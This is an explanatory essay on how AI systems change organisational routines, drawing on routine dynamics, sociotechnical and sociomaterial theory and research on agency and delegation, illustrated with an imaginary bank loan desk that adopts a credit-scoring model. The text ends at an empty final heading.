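# How AI systems change organisational routines and outcomes, and what managers need explained

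## What are a routine, a sociotechnical system and an explainable AI system?

Organisations use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to score loan applications, draft letters and, more recently, carry out whole sequences of office tasks. Introducing such a system often changes the order in which people work and the roles they have, in ways that nobody planned. Organisational researchers studied similar changes long before AI, in coal mines and hospitals among other places, and their studies supply much of the vocabulary for describing them. Explainable AI is a younger field that deals with the reasons people can obtain for a system's outputs. Both fields matter to managers, who are responsible for results that staff and software produce together.

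At the loan desk of an imaginary bank, a clerk records each application and checks the documents that came with it, such as payslips and proof of identity. A loan officer then assesses the application and approves or refuses it. A manager runs the desk and answers for its decisions.

### Routines and the paperwork around them

The desk's work is an organisational routine, a repetitive, recognisable pattern of interdependent actions that several people carry out. This definition comes from *Reconceptualizing Organizational Routines as a Source of Flexibility and Change* (Feldman and Pentland, 2003), which argues against the traditional view that routines make organisations inert. Under this definition, one officer's habit of reading the payslip first is not a routine, since nobody else takes part in it, and neither is a loan that the bank improvises once for a flooded village.

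Feldman, Pentland and colleagues, in *What Is Routine Dynamics?*, trace part of the traditional view to the organisation theorists James March and Herbert Simon, who in 1958 described a routine as a fixed response to a defined stimulus. On this view, the arrival of a loan application sets off a fixed series of steps. In 1982 the economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter compared routines to genes and also to truces, a comparison more useful for a loan desk. People in a firm want different things, and a settled way of working keeps them from fighting over those differences each time. At a bank, the sales staff might want more loans and the risk staff fewer defaults, and the order of steps would settle who gets a say and when.

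Feldman and Pentland split the routine into two aspects. The ostensive aspect is the general idea that people hold of it. Anyone at the desk could list the steps as application, documents, assessment and decision. The performative aspect is what particular people do on particular occasions. On Tuesday, for example, the clerk accepts an employer's letter in place of a missing payslip because she knows the firm, and the officer telephones the applicant about an old debt. A routine needs both aspects, because people need the general idea to recognise Tuesday's events as another loan decision, and the routine happens only when people perform it.

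People use the general idea to guide what they do and to account for it afterwards, and what they do gradually changes the idea. Feldman had already described in 2000 how this changes routines from within. People repair a routine when it gives a bad result, expand it when it opens an opportunity, and strive for something better when the result falls short of their ideals. If the clerk's employer letters cause no trouble, then in a year "checking the documents" may include them. The desk's routine is therefore already changing before any new software arrives, and any comparison of the desk before and after has to allow for that.

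The desk also has a procedure manual, an application form and a case-management program. These artefacts are distinct from the routine, though they are easily mistaken for it because they are easier to inspect. A study of office filing by the anthropologist Lucy Suchman (1983), which Feldman and colleagues recount, shows the difference. The procedure had seven clearly defined steps, but in practice it soon became complicated, and the staff had to use their practical sense to make sure the finished file would look as if they had followed the sequence. A tidy file is therefore weak evidence of how the work was done. A manager who rewrites the manual or replaces the software has changed an artefact, but whether the routine changes depends on what people then do.

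Researchers have reconsidered how far to take this separation. In 2005, Pentland and Feldman treated artefacts as important to a routine but outside the system that generates it. Some readers took this to mean that people could act, and patterns form, without any artefacts, which is plainly false of a loan desk. In 2011, Luciana D'Adderio, a scholar of routines and technology, put artefacts back inside that system. In her account, a written rule shapes the work more or less strongly, depending on the people, tools and aims around it, and hardly ever merely describes the work or fully dictates it. Her account seems the better starting point for software that gives a loan officer a judgement about an applicant, because such software is much harder to ignore than a manual on a shelf.

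### The coal face

A sociotechnical system is the people, tasks, tools and rules that together produce the work, studied as a whole. The idea came from coal-mining research at the Tavistock Institute of Human Relations in London. Miners had worked in small, self-organised groups that each saw the whole job through. Mechanised longwall mining placed them along one long coal face and divided the job among shifts, each with its own specialised task. In *Some Social and Psychological Consequences of the Longwall Method of Coal-Getting*, Trist and Bamforth (1951) argued that the new method had broken up the groups on which both safety and output depended. They proposed designing the technical and social arrangements together, giving neither priority.

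A later Tavistock comparison suggests that machinery need not destroy teams. *Alternative Work Organizations*, a revised part of the 1963 book by Trist, Higgin and colleagues, compares two longwall faces in the same seam at neighbouring pits. Both faces had the same cutting technology and the same set of task roles. On one, 38 men worked in 14 separate groups, each with its own task and pay. On the other, 41 men had formed a single group that shared its pay equally and rotated tasks and shifts by its own rules.

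Management paid the men who cut the coal on the divided face by the yard, so the cutters cared little about what they left for others to dig out. The men who shovelled often failed to finish, and the next group earned extra for clearing up. About a quarter of all time at that face went on work that one group had made for another. Miners missed 20.0 per cent of possible shifts on the divided face and 8.2 per cent on the shared face. Output per man-shift was 3.5 tons on the divided face and 5.3 on the shared face, though the seams differed in thickness. The divided face reached 67 per cent of its own estimated potential and the shared face 95 per cent, but these figures are not adjusted for the divided face's poorer haulage.

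Those figures do not show which feature produced the better results, because pay, rotation and grouping all differed at once, and the men on the shared face had put their own group together. The comparison does show that the same cutting equipment was compatible with two quite different ways of organising work.

### Two hospitals and one kind of scanner

The best-known study of that point comes from radiology. CT (computed tomography) scanners use X-rays and a computer to produce cross-sectional images of the body. Technologists run the scanners, and radiologists, who are doctors, interpret the images. In *Technology as an occasion for structuring* (1986), the sociologist Stephen Barley studied two Massachusetts hospitals, which he called Suburban and Urban, as they introduced identical scanners. He observed both radiology departments before the scanners arrived and for nearly nine months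 after they came into use. He sorted the exchanges between radiologists and technologists into recurring types, which he called scripts, such as giving an order without a reason. *A Dynamic Theory of Expertise and Occupational Boundaries in New Technology Implementation* (Black, Carlile and Repenning, 2004) retells the study in detail.

Suburban began with one radiologist and two technologists who all knew CT, and two technologists who did not. In the first weeks, the technologists explained what they were doing and the radiologist confirmed it. He stated his preferences and often gave his reasons. By the end of the third week, they were solving problems together. In the fourth week, five radiologists with no CT experience began to rotate through. Technologists began discreetly teaching their superiors, and some radiologists asked technologists what a scan showed, which reversed the usual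 roles. Radiologists also blamed technologists for the machine's faults. The radiologists grew anxious and hostile and eventually withdrew to their office, and the technologists made the routine scanning decisions without them.

At Urban, by contrast, the radiologists had the CT expertise. The hospital recruited one radiologist with CT experience, assigned another from its own staff who had kept up with the literature, and transferred in eight technologists skilled in other kinds of imaging. The radiologists gave orders, usually without explaining them, and sometimes contradicted their own orders or took over the controls. The technologists saw no pattern in this, so they kept asking what to do next. The radiologists concluded that the technologists were not trying to learn, and took more control. After four weeks, the radiologists stayed out of the scanning area to encourage independence,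 but the technologists came to the office to ask questions, and the radiologists derided them. By the end of the sixth week, the radiologists had returned to the scanner.

Doctors at Urban loosened their control only when the department transferred the four technologists they thought least competent and radiologists new to CT began to rotate in. A similar rotation had worsened relations at Suburban, but at Urban the newcomers asked the technologists for help, and they worked through scans together. Technologists gained a real share of the decisions, but doctors remained present and, over the 37 weeks, kept more of their traditional authority than the doctors at Suburban did.

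Barley was arguing against technological determinism, the view that a technology fixes how people organise around it. The sociologist Charles Perrow had put this view in an often-quoted form, with technology as the independent variable and structure as the dependent one. Identical scanners in similar departments led to different divisions of labour, which should not have happened if that were right. The departments differed in who knew how to use the machine when it arrived, and Barley suggested that this relative expertise might explain the divergence. Black and colleagues built a simulation of this explanation, in which the benefits of the scanner are likely to come fastest when doctors and technologists have a balance of skill in operating it. Because they based the model on the same two hospitals, it is not an independent test of Barley's explanation.

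In *Same technology, different outcome?*, Hunter (2010) reanalysed Barley's data using a transformed measure of the outcome, a power curve instead of a straight line, and fewer variables to separate the phases. On those assumptions, the two departments did not delegate decisions at different rates or pass through different numbers of phases. This undermines the claim that the departments ended up measurably different in structure. It casts much less doubt on what Barley saw and heard, such as doctors retreating from the scanner in one hospital and asking for help beside it in the other.

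Although technological determinism fails, the technology itself still matters. In *Materiality and change*, Leonardi and Barley (2008) complain that researchers, in rejecting determinism, stopped looking at what particular technologies allow and prevent. They would rather know why different organisations so often get similar results from the same technology. In their example, ultrasound, the person holding the probe has to interpret the current image to decide what to look at next. Radiologists could therefore either give that person some freedom to interpret or perform every examination themselves. Most chose to give the freedom, and twenty years later ultrasound operators in almost all hospitals had more diagnostic knowledge and autonomy than most other technologists. The machine had made this arrangement much easier than the alternative, but not compulsory. Researchers call a technology's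 own contribution to events its material agency, though they dispute what the term means.

### AI systems, and knowing why they do what they do

"AI" covers systems that would handle different parts of the loan desk's work. Predictive AI scores or classifies cases, for example by using records of past loans to estimate how likely a new applicant is to fall behind on repayments. Generative AI produces text, code or images, and could draft the refusal letter or summarise a long file for the officer. Agentic AI pursues a goal over many steps with little direction. If told to complete a file, it might detect that a payslip is missing, write to the applicant, check the reply and pass the case on. These types differ in what the system does in the work, but not necessarily in how engineers built it. The language model that drafts the letters can also drive an agent once the bank connects it to other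 software.

Opacity is how hard it is for a person to know why a system gave a particular output. It depends on the person as well as the system, since the engineer who built a scoring model may understand a score that the officer does not. Its causes range from commercial secrecy to the complexity of the model.

Explainability is the degree to which a given person can get reasons for a system's output that they can understand and use. It therefore depends on who the person is and what they need the reasons for. A list of the model's most influential variables may be enough for an engineer looking for a fault but useless to an applicant who wants to know what to do differently.

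Oversight is the ability and authority to notice that a system is working badly, to intervene, and to answer for the result. A manager lacks oversight if they see the errors but have no power to switch the system off, or if they have that power but never look at the applications it refuses.

### The loan desk gets a scoring system

Now suppose the bank gives the officer a predictive scoring system. After the clerk checks the documents, the system takes the applicant's details and displays a number for the risk of default, which the officer reads before assessing the file. The bank adds one line to the manual, which still lists the four steps in the same order and still leaves the decision to the officer.

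The manual will not show how the clerk's and the officer's work changes, for the reasons that Suchman's filing clerks illustrate. Somebody has to find out whether the clerk still chases documents that do not affect the score, how long the officer now spends on a file, and who makes the final decision when the officer disagrees with the score.

If something has changed, the software might have caused it by making some actions easier than others. But the cause could also be new targets that the bank introduced at the same time, or the fact that only a junior analyst in the branch understood the scores. The hospitals Barley studied give reason to expect that a second branch with the same software could turn out differently.

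Suppose refusals at the desk rise by a fifth in the first three months. The manager needs to know whether the rise came from the model, from the way clerks now enter the data, or from officers who have stopped overruling the system's scores. She could not learn this from even a good explanation of why one applicant scored poorly.

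## What does it mean to say that a technology acts?

The loan desk's manager wants to know whether refusals rose because of the scoring model or because of the people around it. She is assuming that the software can contribute something of its own. Material agency is the capacity of a technology to do things that people do not fully control at that moment. The term does not imply that the technology wants anything. Suppose the scoring system recalculates every applicant's risk overnight, and someone the officer meant to approve on Monday has a poor score on Tuesday. Nobody at the desk chose this change, but the officer has to deal with it.

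Few researchers would deny that such things happen, but they describe them very differently. Some hold that only people act, while others hold that people and software do not exist independently of each other. The view a researcher takes affects what they look for when a routine changes, and what a manager might try to change in response.

### Only people act

Wanda Orlikowski, who studies technology and organisations at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, started from the sociologist Anthony Giddens's theory of structuration. For Giddens, social structure consists of rules and resources that exist only while people draw on them. In *An Interview with Wanda Orlikowski* (Shove, Baeriswyl and Orlikowski, 2025), she connects the theory's appeal to growing up under apartheid in South Africa, a structure that became real because everybody enacted it every day.

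*Using Technology and Constituting Structures* (Orlikowski, 2000) argues that the rules and resources that structure work appear only when people use a program regularly. Orlikowski called the resulting pattern of use a technology-in-practice. She and other researchers had earlier supposed that designers build rules into software and that users then take them up. But a program that nobody opens is code and data on a disk, and it structures nobody's work. American taxpayers, for example, can use tax software to complete a return, to print blank forms to fill in by hand, or to study the tax code. For most of the year they ignore the software, and during that time there is no technology-in-practice.

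Her main evidence came from Lotus Notes, a program for email and shared discussion databases. At a consulting firm she called Alpha, the chief information officer bought thousands of copies so that consultants in different offices would stop solving the same problems separately. Alpha's 40 or so technical support staff used Notes this way, exchanging solutions and building their own databases, but the consultants mostly did not. Orlikowski followed half a dozen managers and partners for a few days after their training and found that they used it for an average of two minutes a day, usually to check for email. Some doubted that it was useful for managing clients. Others avoided it because the firm expected them to bill nearly every hour to a client, and they could not bill the time they spent learning Notes. The support staff were not expected to bill their time this way, and they already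 had a habit of helping each other.

Orlikowski recognised that a machine's physical properties limit what people can do with it. The limits are tighter when the machine belongs to a larger system, so an air traffic controller has less freedom with a workstation than with a computer at home. Within those limits, Orlikowski argued, users can always "choose to do otherwise", a phrase she took from Giddens.

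Boudreau and Robey (2005), in *Enacting Integrated Information Technology*, applied the same approach to a harder case, enterprise resource planning (ERP) systems. These systems connect much of an organisation's administration, such as accounts and purchasing, in one program, and are reputed to make everyone work in the same way. Staff at a large government agency at first avoided their new ERP system as much as they could. Later, influenced by project leaders, experienced users and colleagues, they learned to use it by improvising and worked around its constraints in ways nobody had intended. Boudreau and Robey concluded that users can resist and reinvent even this kind of technology.

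That conclusion seems right, but the workarounds are also evidence that the software itself contributed. Staff needed a workaround only because the system prevented something, and what it prevented must have influenced the workaround they chose. Robey later made a related criticism of his own work. In *Information Technology, Materiality, and Organizational Change* (Robey, Anderson and Raymond, 2013), he looks back on forty years of explaining computer-related change through politics, learning and other social processes. He and his colleagues point out that those explanations would fit a new marketing programme just as well. Such explanations can be true and still leave out why the software mattered.

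Robey and colleagues also show how easily organisation theorists came to overlook machinery. Joan Woodward's 1965 study compared manufacturers by how they physically made things, from single items to continuous flows. Two years later, Charles Perrow redefined technology by the variety and difficulty of the problems an organisation handles, so that the term would cover schools as well as factories. Researchers could then measure "technology" with a questionnaire, without looking at any equipment.

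### Resistance and accommodation

Andrew Pickering, a sociologist of science, gave equipment a much larger part in *The Mangle of Practice* (1995). He described research as a back-and-forth between scientists and their apparatus. A scientist builds a device with a goal in mind, then stands back to see what it does. When the device does not do what was intended, the scientist has met what Pickering calls a resistance. The scientist then makes an accommodation, by changing the device, the theory behind it or the goal, and tries again.

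One of Pickering's examples is the bubble chamber, a vessel of liquid in which passing particles leave visible trails. Its inventor, Donald Glaser, wanted to use it on cosmic rays but could not get the chamber to operate at the moment a ray went through. He eventually took it to particle accelerators, where physicists know when the particles will arrive. Glaser could not have foreseen this difficulty, and it changed what he was trying to do. On Pickering's account, only the scientist has goals, but the liquid's behaviour still altered the course of the work.

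The same pattern could occur at the loan desk. The clerk enters a farmer's income, which arrives in two large payments a year, and the system rejects it as an error. She tries the annual total, which the system also rejects, and then a monthly average, which it accepts. From then on she enters averages for every farmer. This practice isn't in the manual, and the model's designers didn't tell her to do it, but it may well affect the scores the manager is trying to understand.

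### The same terms for people and things

Pickering attributed goals only to humans, whereas actor-network theory, which Bruno Latour, Michel Callon and others developed from the 1980s, describes humans and things in the same terms. *Artifacts at the centre of routines* (D'Adderio, 2011) contrasts the theory with two older views. Realists hold that an artefact has stable properties of its own, which allow some ways of working and rule out others. Social constructivists hold that its properties depend on how groups of people interpret it, so even an apparent physical limit is an interpretation that people have settled on. In actor-network theory, an artefact gets its properties from its links to other things and people. Anything that makes a difference within such a network, human or not, is an "actant".

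Latour's best-known example is a hydraulic door closer, which stores energy from the person who opens the door and releases it slowly to shut the door. The building's owner could have given this job to a porter, but designers delegated it to a device. They also inscribed in the device their assumptions about who would come through, and Latour noticed that a stiff closer keeps out people too weak to push the door. A researcher who wanted to understand who gets into the building would have to study the door closer as carefully as they would study a porter.

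The advantage of this method is that the researcher does not decide in advance where the important causes lie. Its disadvantage is that using the same vocabulary for people and technologies leaves out a difference that matters a great deal at a bank, where the manager can ask the clerk for her reasons and hold her to them. Supporters can fairly answer that they are proposing a way to describe events, not claiming that a door closer has a porter's duties. But then anyone who wants to use the description to assign responsibility must first add to it.

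D'Adderio drew on these ideas when she argued that written procedures rarely either dictate the work or merely describe it. Building a procedure into software can give it more influence over the work and make it last longer.

She had studied one such case at a manufacturer, the engineering freeze, which fixes a design so that others can rely on it. The company had put its freeze procedure into software. In repeated cycles, engineers' work moved closer to the procedure, diverged from it, and then came under a revised version of it. A researcher who visited only while the work was moving closer to the procedure might have concluded that the software determined the work, while one who visited during the divergence might have concluded that it hardly mattered.

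Artefacts also change what people can do. D'Adderio cites work on the stock ticker, which showed traders price changes in distant places as they happened. Traders could then chart the movements and develop techniques for analysing the charts. Software also brings in assumptions from elsewhere, because its developers draw on the experience of a whole industry. Those assumptions may not suit the organisation that buys it. At the loan desk, a model whose developers assumed that borrowers earn a salary would bring that assumption into a farming district.

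### Overlapping tiles

Paul Leonardi took a position between Orlikowski's early view and actor-network theory. He uses the word imbrication for the way human and material agencies overlap and depend on each other, like the tegula and imbrex, the overlapping tiles that ancient Greek and Roman builders used to channel rain off roofs. In *Sociomateriality as a Lens for Design*, Leonardi and Rodriguez-Lluesma (2012) describe both agencies as capabilities for action that differ with respect to intention. The two remain distinct even when they work together, just as a builder can remove and replace a single tile in a roof.

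Whether agency requires intention depends partly on how we define "agent". A door closer and a scoring model both qualify if an agent only has to make a difference that others must deal with, but not if it must have aims or be able to choose otherwise. Intention is a poor guide to why routines change, because people usually reproduce or alter the structures of their work inadvertently, as Orlikowski herself observes. The clerk who enters monthly averages, for example, only wants to finish the farmer's file. Intention matters much more when the bank has to decide who is accountable for the refusals.

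Leonardi explains change using two further terms, affordance and constraint. An affordance is what a technology lets a given user do, and a constraint is what it stops that user from doing. Both depend on the user's goals. A form that accepts only salaried income is a constraint for a clerk serving a farmer, but it may be an affordance for an auditor who wants every file to look alike.

He developed the account through a field study of engineers at an American car company who used computers to simulate crashes, which let them test designs without wrecking prototypes. The engineers could change how they organised their work or get the software changed. He asked what determined which of the two they changed when they could not reach a goal.

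The sequence starts with the routines and software left by earlier changes. When engineers came to see the software as a constraint, they had it altered. When they saw the altered software's new capability as an affordance, a chance to achieve a goal that had been out of reach, they changed the routine to use it. Leonardi found that the new organisation of work then led to further changes in the technology. Each round became the starting point for the next, and people called some of the results "technological" and others "organisational", although both came from the same process.

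A round at the loan desk might begin when the officer finds that the system cannot handle seasonal income, and the bank adds a field for it. The clerk then notices that she can use the field to sort seasonal workers' files from the rest, and she starts passing them to the officer together on Fridays. The officer now compares these applicants with each other for the first time, and asks for a screen that shows them side by side. The staff changed how they assess these applicants before they had the screen, but a consultant who arrived after it was installed might report that the screen caused the change.

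This pattern depends on a technology that its users can get changed. Boudreau and Robey's government staff also met constraints, but they changed how they worked, whereas Leonardi's engineers had the technology changed. This is probably because an ERP system is much harder for its users to change. Most loan officers probably have the same difficulty with a scoring model that the bank has bought from a supplier. If they see the model as a constraint, they may well work around it, as the clerk did with monthly averages, and leave the model as it was.

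The reasoning can also become circular. If a researcher infers from a later software change that people had perceived a constraint, no evidence could count against the claim that constraints lead to software changes. The researcher needs evidence of what people thought before the change. Following people over a long period can provide it. Interviews afterwards are less reliable because people have already found reasons for what they did.

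Robey and colleagues also rely on affordances and, like Leonardi, keep the artefact distinct from its social setting. Cecchi (2024), in *Rôle des routines et de leurs artefacts*, combines affordance with the actor-network idea of inscription to explain how an organisation's routines can be both standardised and flexible. The two ideas fit together fairly well, since inscription concerns what designers build into an artefact and affordance concerns what particular users can do with it.

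### One piece of rope

Orlikowski, meanwhile, was studying virtual worlds in the early 2000s and, as she recalls in the interview with Shove and Baeriswyl, her existing theories were not working. She drew partly on Karen Barad, a philosopher who had trained as a physicist. She stopped treating people and materials as separate things that interact and began treating them as inseparable. On this entanglement view, the social and the material have no separate existence before practice produces them.

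Barad's argument starts from the physicist Niels Bohr, who held that a physicist cannot separate a measurement's result from the apparatus that produces it. Barad argues more generally that no natural line divides an object from the means of observing it, so observations do not describe objects that were already there with fixed properties of their own. Orlikowski applied the idea to work. In her view, the practice of lending with scores makes loan officers and scores what they are, so an officer and a scoring system do not exist separately before they meet. In 2008 she and Susan Scott proposed writing "sociomaterial" without a hyphen, so that the spelling would not suggest two parts.

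The idea that a technology has no properties of its own before people use it is easier to accept for some technologies than for others. Orlikowski and Scott studied hotels and the review site TripAdvisor, where a hotel's rank depends on guests' reviews and an algorithm, and hotel managers change what they do in the hope of a better rank. It makes little sense to ask what the rank was like before any of this happened. A CT scanner is a harder case because it already exists as a machine before anyone uses it.

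Leonardi and Rodriguez-Lluesma compare the two views to rope. Imbrication is two pieces tied in a knot that someone could undo, while entanglement is a single piece with nothing to untie. They object that a designer who accepts entanglement cannot take a practice apart and reassemble it better. They discuss a study of the Norwegian tax authority's online estimates, in which Bratteteig and Verne warned that citizens who see such an arrangement as an inseparable tangle may give up on it.

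That objection has practical force, but the entanglement view may be inconvenient and still be correct. Leonardi and Rodriguez-Lluesma make a better argument with the example of a key. A key's power to open a door belongs to the relation between the two, because the key has no such power without the door. The power also depends on people who know how to use keys. Even so, the key and the door are separate objects. A researcher can therefore accept that what a technology does depends on its relations without accepting that the technology does not exist outside them.

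They do accept that entanglement describes some experiences well. When a tool works smoothly, people stop noticing it as a separate thing. An officer with a year's practice, for example, may take in the score along with the applicant's name. When something goes wrong, people notice the tool again. A manager who is asking why refusals have jumped already sees it as a separate thing.

Critical realists pressed the objection further. They hold that things have properties and powers whether or not anyone is using or observing them, and that people always act within social structures that existed before them. Alistair Mutch argued that researchers who start from inseparability struggle to say which features of a technology made a difference, and that they neglect wider social structures. Philip Faulkner and Jochen Runde objected that two things can affect each other deeply without being inseparable.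 A critical realist would add that the scoring model was running on the bank's server before the officer first logged in, and that the order of events matters when explaining what caused what.

Defenders of the entanglement view reply that things can be inseparable and still distinguishable. In Barad's terms, each practice makes an "agential cut", a boundary between one thing and another that holds within that practice. An auditor who runs the same hundred files through the old model and the new one makes such a cut between the model and the staff, and can then report a difference between the models. On this view, he cannot claim that the boundary between model and staff exists independently of the audit.

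This reply answers the complaint that nobody could ever describe the technology's part, but it makes the answer depend on the practice that produced it. This matters when the same model is used at a second branch. A critical realist would expect the model to treat seasonal income the same way there, because that treatment is a property of the model, although its effects might differ. A researcher committed to entanglement would have less reason to expect anything to carry over before studying the second branch. For ordinary software, the realist's expectation seems safer, since a bank can copy a program to another office and check that it returns the same scores.

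The entanglement view is also hard to put into words consistently. The word "user", for example, assumes that the person and the technology are separate. When Shove and Baeriswyl asked Orlikowski about the word, she agreed that she was still struggling to find a replacement. She added that people often do experience themselves as users, subject to whatever platforms and algorithms are doing.

Even if the model and the staff are fully separate things, they may not have made separate contributions to the result. Suppose the desk used to refuse 100 applications a quarter, and the bank introduced the scoring model together with a new target for reducing defaults. Refusals would have risen to 104 with the model alone and to 103 with the target alone. With both they rise to 120, because officers anxious about defaults treat a middling score as a reason to refuse. The model therefore adds 17 refusals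 at a desk that already has the target, but only 4 at the old desk. Both figures are correct, and no single number gives the model's share because most of the rise comes from the combination.

The manager can still get a useful answer if she asks a narrower question, such as how many refusals there would be with the target but without the model. That question has a definite answer, which is 103 in this invented case, and so does the question of how many there would be with the model but without the target. Both questions are meaningful under the imbrication view and critical realism. They can also fit the entanglement view, if the separation between model and target is treated as a cut made by the particular comparison.

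### Explaining one change at the loan desk

Suppose the clerk used to chase employers for missing letters but, six months after the system arrived, no longer does. The system's score does not take these letters into account. Researchers holding different positions would accept different kinds of explanation for the change and look for different evidence.

| Position | What would explain the change | What a researcher would look for |
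|---|---|---|
| Enactment | The clerk and her colleagues came to treat a score as enough, in a branch that rewards quick decisions | Differences between groups who have the same software |
| Resistance and accommodation | The system had no place to record the letter, and after several attempts the clerk gave up collecting it | The order of attempts, failures and adjustments |
| Actor-network theory | The designers' idea of a complete file, the entry screen, the clerk and the branch's targets formed a network in which the letter had no part | Every link, including decisions that designers made elsewhere |
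| Imbrication | The score let the clerk finish a file without the letter, and she saw this as a chance to save time | What the software allowed, and what she thought of it before she changed her habits |
| Entanglement | Lending with scores has become a different practice, in which a "complete file" is a different thing | How the staff's daily work now defines files, clerks and scores |
| Critical realism | A model that ignores letters and a bank that already prized speed together made the old habit costly | What happens when the bank changes one of these and leaves the other |

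Some of these explanations could be true together. If a clerk at a second branch used the same software and still chased letters, that would support the enactment account. It would not refute the imbrication account, since the second clerk may want different things from the system. The remedy depends on the explanation. If the pressure for speed is the cause, the bank could relax its targets without changing the software. If the clerk stopped because the system had nowhere to record a letter, the remedy may be a new field on the screen, which somebody would have to persuade the supplier to add.

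## Does AI act in a different way from earlier workplace technology?

Researchers developed theories of material agency by studying tax software, office databases and crash simulations, all of which did things their users had not planned. A credit-scoring model could be one more case to which imbrication or entanglement applies. Many organisational researchers now think these theories do not fully account for AI, because the makers of an AI system often did not write the rule it follows, and because some systems start tasks nobody asked for. Their critics reply that describing AI this way treats a product as a colleague and draws attention away from the people who built and bought it.

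### A rule that nobody wrote

If the bank had automated part of its assessment years ago, an analyst would have written a rule, such as refusing anyone whose repayments would exceed 40 per cent of income, and a programmer would have coded it. An officer who wondered why the program had refused someone could look up the rule, and the bank could change the rule by editing a line of code.

The scoring system's engineers, by contrast, chose a set of past loans, decided what would count as a default, and ran a procedure that adjusted thousands of numerical values until the outputs closely matched the past results. Nobody at the supplier decided how the finished model would treat a farmer's income. The engineers may find out only by entering details of invented farmers and comparing the scores.

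*Managing Artificial Intelligence* (Berente, Gu and colleagues, 2021) describes managing AI as making decisions about its autonomy, learning and inscrutability. Autonomy is the system's capacity to act without human intervention, learning is its improvement through data, and inscrutability is close to opacity, as discussed in earlier sections. The three depend on each other. A model that learns from more kinds of data may predict better but be harder to understand, and a bank that cannot understand the model has less information for deciding how much autonomy to give it.

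In lending, AI differs from earlier technology less in learning from data than in the size and complexity of the rule it produces. Long before the present interest in AI, banks used statistical scorecards, whose points analysts had worked out from past loans. A scorecard fits on one page. It might give 30 points for five years in the same job and take away 20 for a missed payment, and an officer can add up the score herself. The engineers could print all of the scoring model's thousands of values and still be unable to tell her in a few sentences how it treats farmers.

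Many scoring models also stop learning between updates, so on any given day such a model is as fixed as a printed table. Over several years, however, it may change. If the bank retrains the model every January on its own recent loans, the officers' decisions become part of the data. The bank finds out whether people repay only when it has lent to them, so this year's refusals leave gaps in next year's records. People repeatedly revised the freeze procedure that D'Adderio studied too, but they rewrote it themselves, whereas the loan officers would change the model's rule without meaning to, just by doing their jobs.

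Autonomy is most obvious in agentic systems, such as an agent that chases missing payslips overnight. Older software, such as a bank's payment program, can also send reminders overnight, but somebody specified when it would send them and what they would contain. The agent's next step depends on what it finds in the file, and its makers could not have listed all the steps in advance.

Berente and colleagues treat AI as a moving frontier of computing, so the systems that count as AI change over time. General claims about how AI acts can therefore be hard to interpret. A scorecard has little autonomy and almost no inscrutability, while an agent that runs on a language model may have much of both. Anyone who claims that AI acts in a new way needs to say which system they mean.

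### Who makes the rule and who picks the action

Murray, Rhymer and Sirmon (2021), in *Humans and Technology*, sort these systems by what they do in a routine. They separate protocol development, or working out what should be done in which circumstances, from action selection, or choosing what to do in the case at hand. In their view, newer technologies differ from older ones because they can do either or both. People and technology then share the capacity to act, which Murray and colleagues call conjoined agency. This sharing can take four forms, and the loan desk could use any of them.

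| Form of conjoined agency | Who develops the protocol | Who selects the action | The loan desk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assisting | People | People | A credit committee writes the lending rules, a program calculates each applicant's debts as a share of income, and the officer decides |
| Arresting | People | Technology | The committee sets a limit on repayments, and the program refuses every application above it, whatever the officer thinks |
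| Augmenting | Technology | People | A model derives its rule for rating risk from past loans, and the officer reads the score and decides |
| Automating | Technology | Technology | A model derives the rule, and the system approves or refuses without an officer |

The desk described so far, where an officer works with a scoring system, has the augmenting form. The arresting form takes the decision away from the officer without any machine learning, so a bank that worries about its officers losing their discretion should worry about that form too. Its one advantage is that the manager can read the rule. In the augmenting form the officer keeps the decision, but neither she nor the manager can look up the rule behind the score. If refusals rise under the arresting form, the manager may find the reason in the committee's minutes, whereas under the augmenting form the manager has to examine both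 the model and what the officer does with the score.

Real arrangements do not fit neatly into the four categories. The model may estimate that an applicant has a 10 per cent risk of default, but somebody at the bank has to decide whether 10 per cent is too much, so people have made part of the protocol. An officer with forty files to finish might also approve every good score and refuse every poor one. The manual still gives her the final decision, but the outcomes are almost the same as they would be without her. A researcher would have to watch her work, or at least count how often she departs from the score, before classifying the desk. Mixed cases of this kind may become common. *Competing With Smart Machines* (2025), which concerns the "dark side" of conjoined agency, belongs to a line of research in which scholars consider semi-automation more likely than mass unemployment.

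Murray and colleagues also write that these technologies can exercise "intentionality", which Leonardi and Rodriguez-Lluesma had used to distinguish human agency from material agency. The four forms do not depend on this claim, because a manager can work out whether a person or the software made the rule, and which of them chose the action, without deciding whether software has aims.

*The Concept of Agency in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, by De’ and Dattathrani, argues that researchers need to distinguish what AI does from what traditional information systems do and from what people do. It proposes dimensions and degrees of agency for making these distinctions. An AI agent that chooses its next step could then have more agency than a scorecard in one respect but not in another. This seems to fit the loan desk better than a yes-or-no answer about whether "AI" has agency.

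### Delegation in both directions

Baird and Maruping (2021), in *The Next Generation of Research on IS Use*, argue that some information systems (IS) can now take on tasks with ambiguous requirements and seek the best outcome under uncertainty, and that such systems are not always subordinate to the people who use them. Research on workplace software usually examines how people use a tool to pursue a goal and whether they benefit, an approach that Baird and Maruping say treats the system as passive. They propose studying delegation instead, in which one party transfers rights and responsibilities for a task to another.

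The basic unit of their framework is a person paired with a system, each with its own abilities, preferences and role. Delegation involves appraisal, distribution and coordination. Suppose the officer is considering having a system read bank statements. She appraises it by comparing its reading of some old statements with her own. She then distributes the work so that the system reads statements and she telephones applicants. To coordinate, she has the system mark any statement it cannot read, and she checks one in twenty of the rest.

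AI systems can also delegate tasks to people, which is what *Task delegation from AI to humans* examines. If the system settles 88 of every 100 applications and sends the officer the 12 it rates as uncertain, it now decides what she works on. After a year of seeing only difficult files, she may have a poorer sense of what an ordinary applicant looks like, which she needs to judge the difficult ones. A survey of how often she uses the system and how much she likes it would probably miss this, whereas a study of delegation would start with who passes which tasks to whom.

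Delegating to an AI system is only partly like delegating to a person. Economists analyse delegation with principal-agent theory, in which the person who hands over a task knows less about it than the person who does it, and the two may want different things. Similar problems arise with software. The officer does not know how the system reached its result, and a model built to predict defaults may serve the bank badly if the bank also wants to keep its farming customers. But the theory's standard remedies, such as a bonus for good work or the threat of dismissal, do not work on a program because it has no pay or career.

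"Responsibility" is ambiguous in this account, because it can mean having the job of doing a task or answering for how it went. The bank can give a system responsibility in the first sense. But when an applicant complains, someone at the bank has to answer, and if the officer assumed that the system had taken over both kinds of responsibility, there may be nobody who expects to. The language of delegation is useful for tracing who or what now does a task, as long as nobody takes it to mean that accountability has moved too.

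### Options and verdicts

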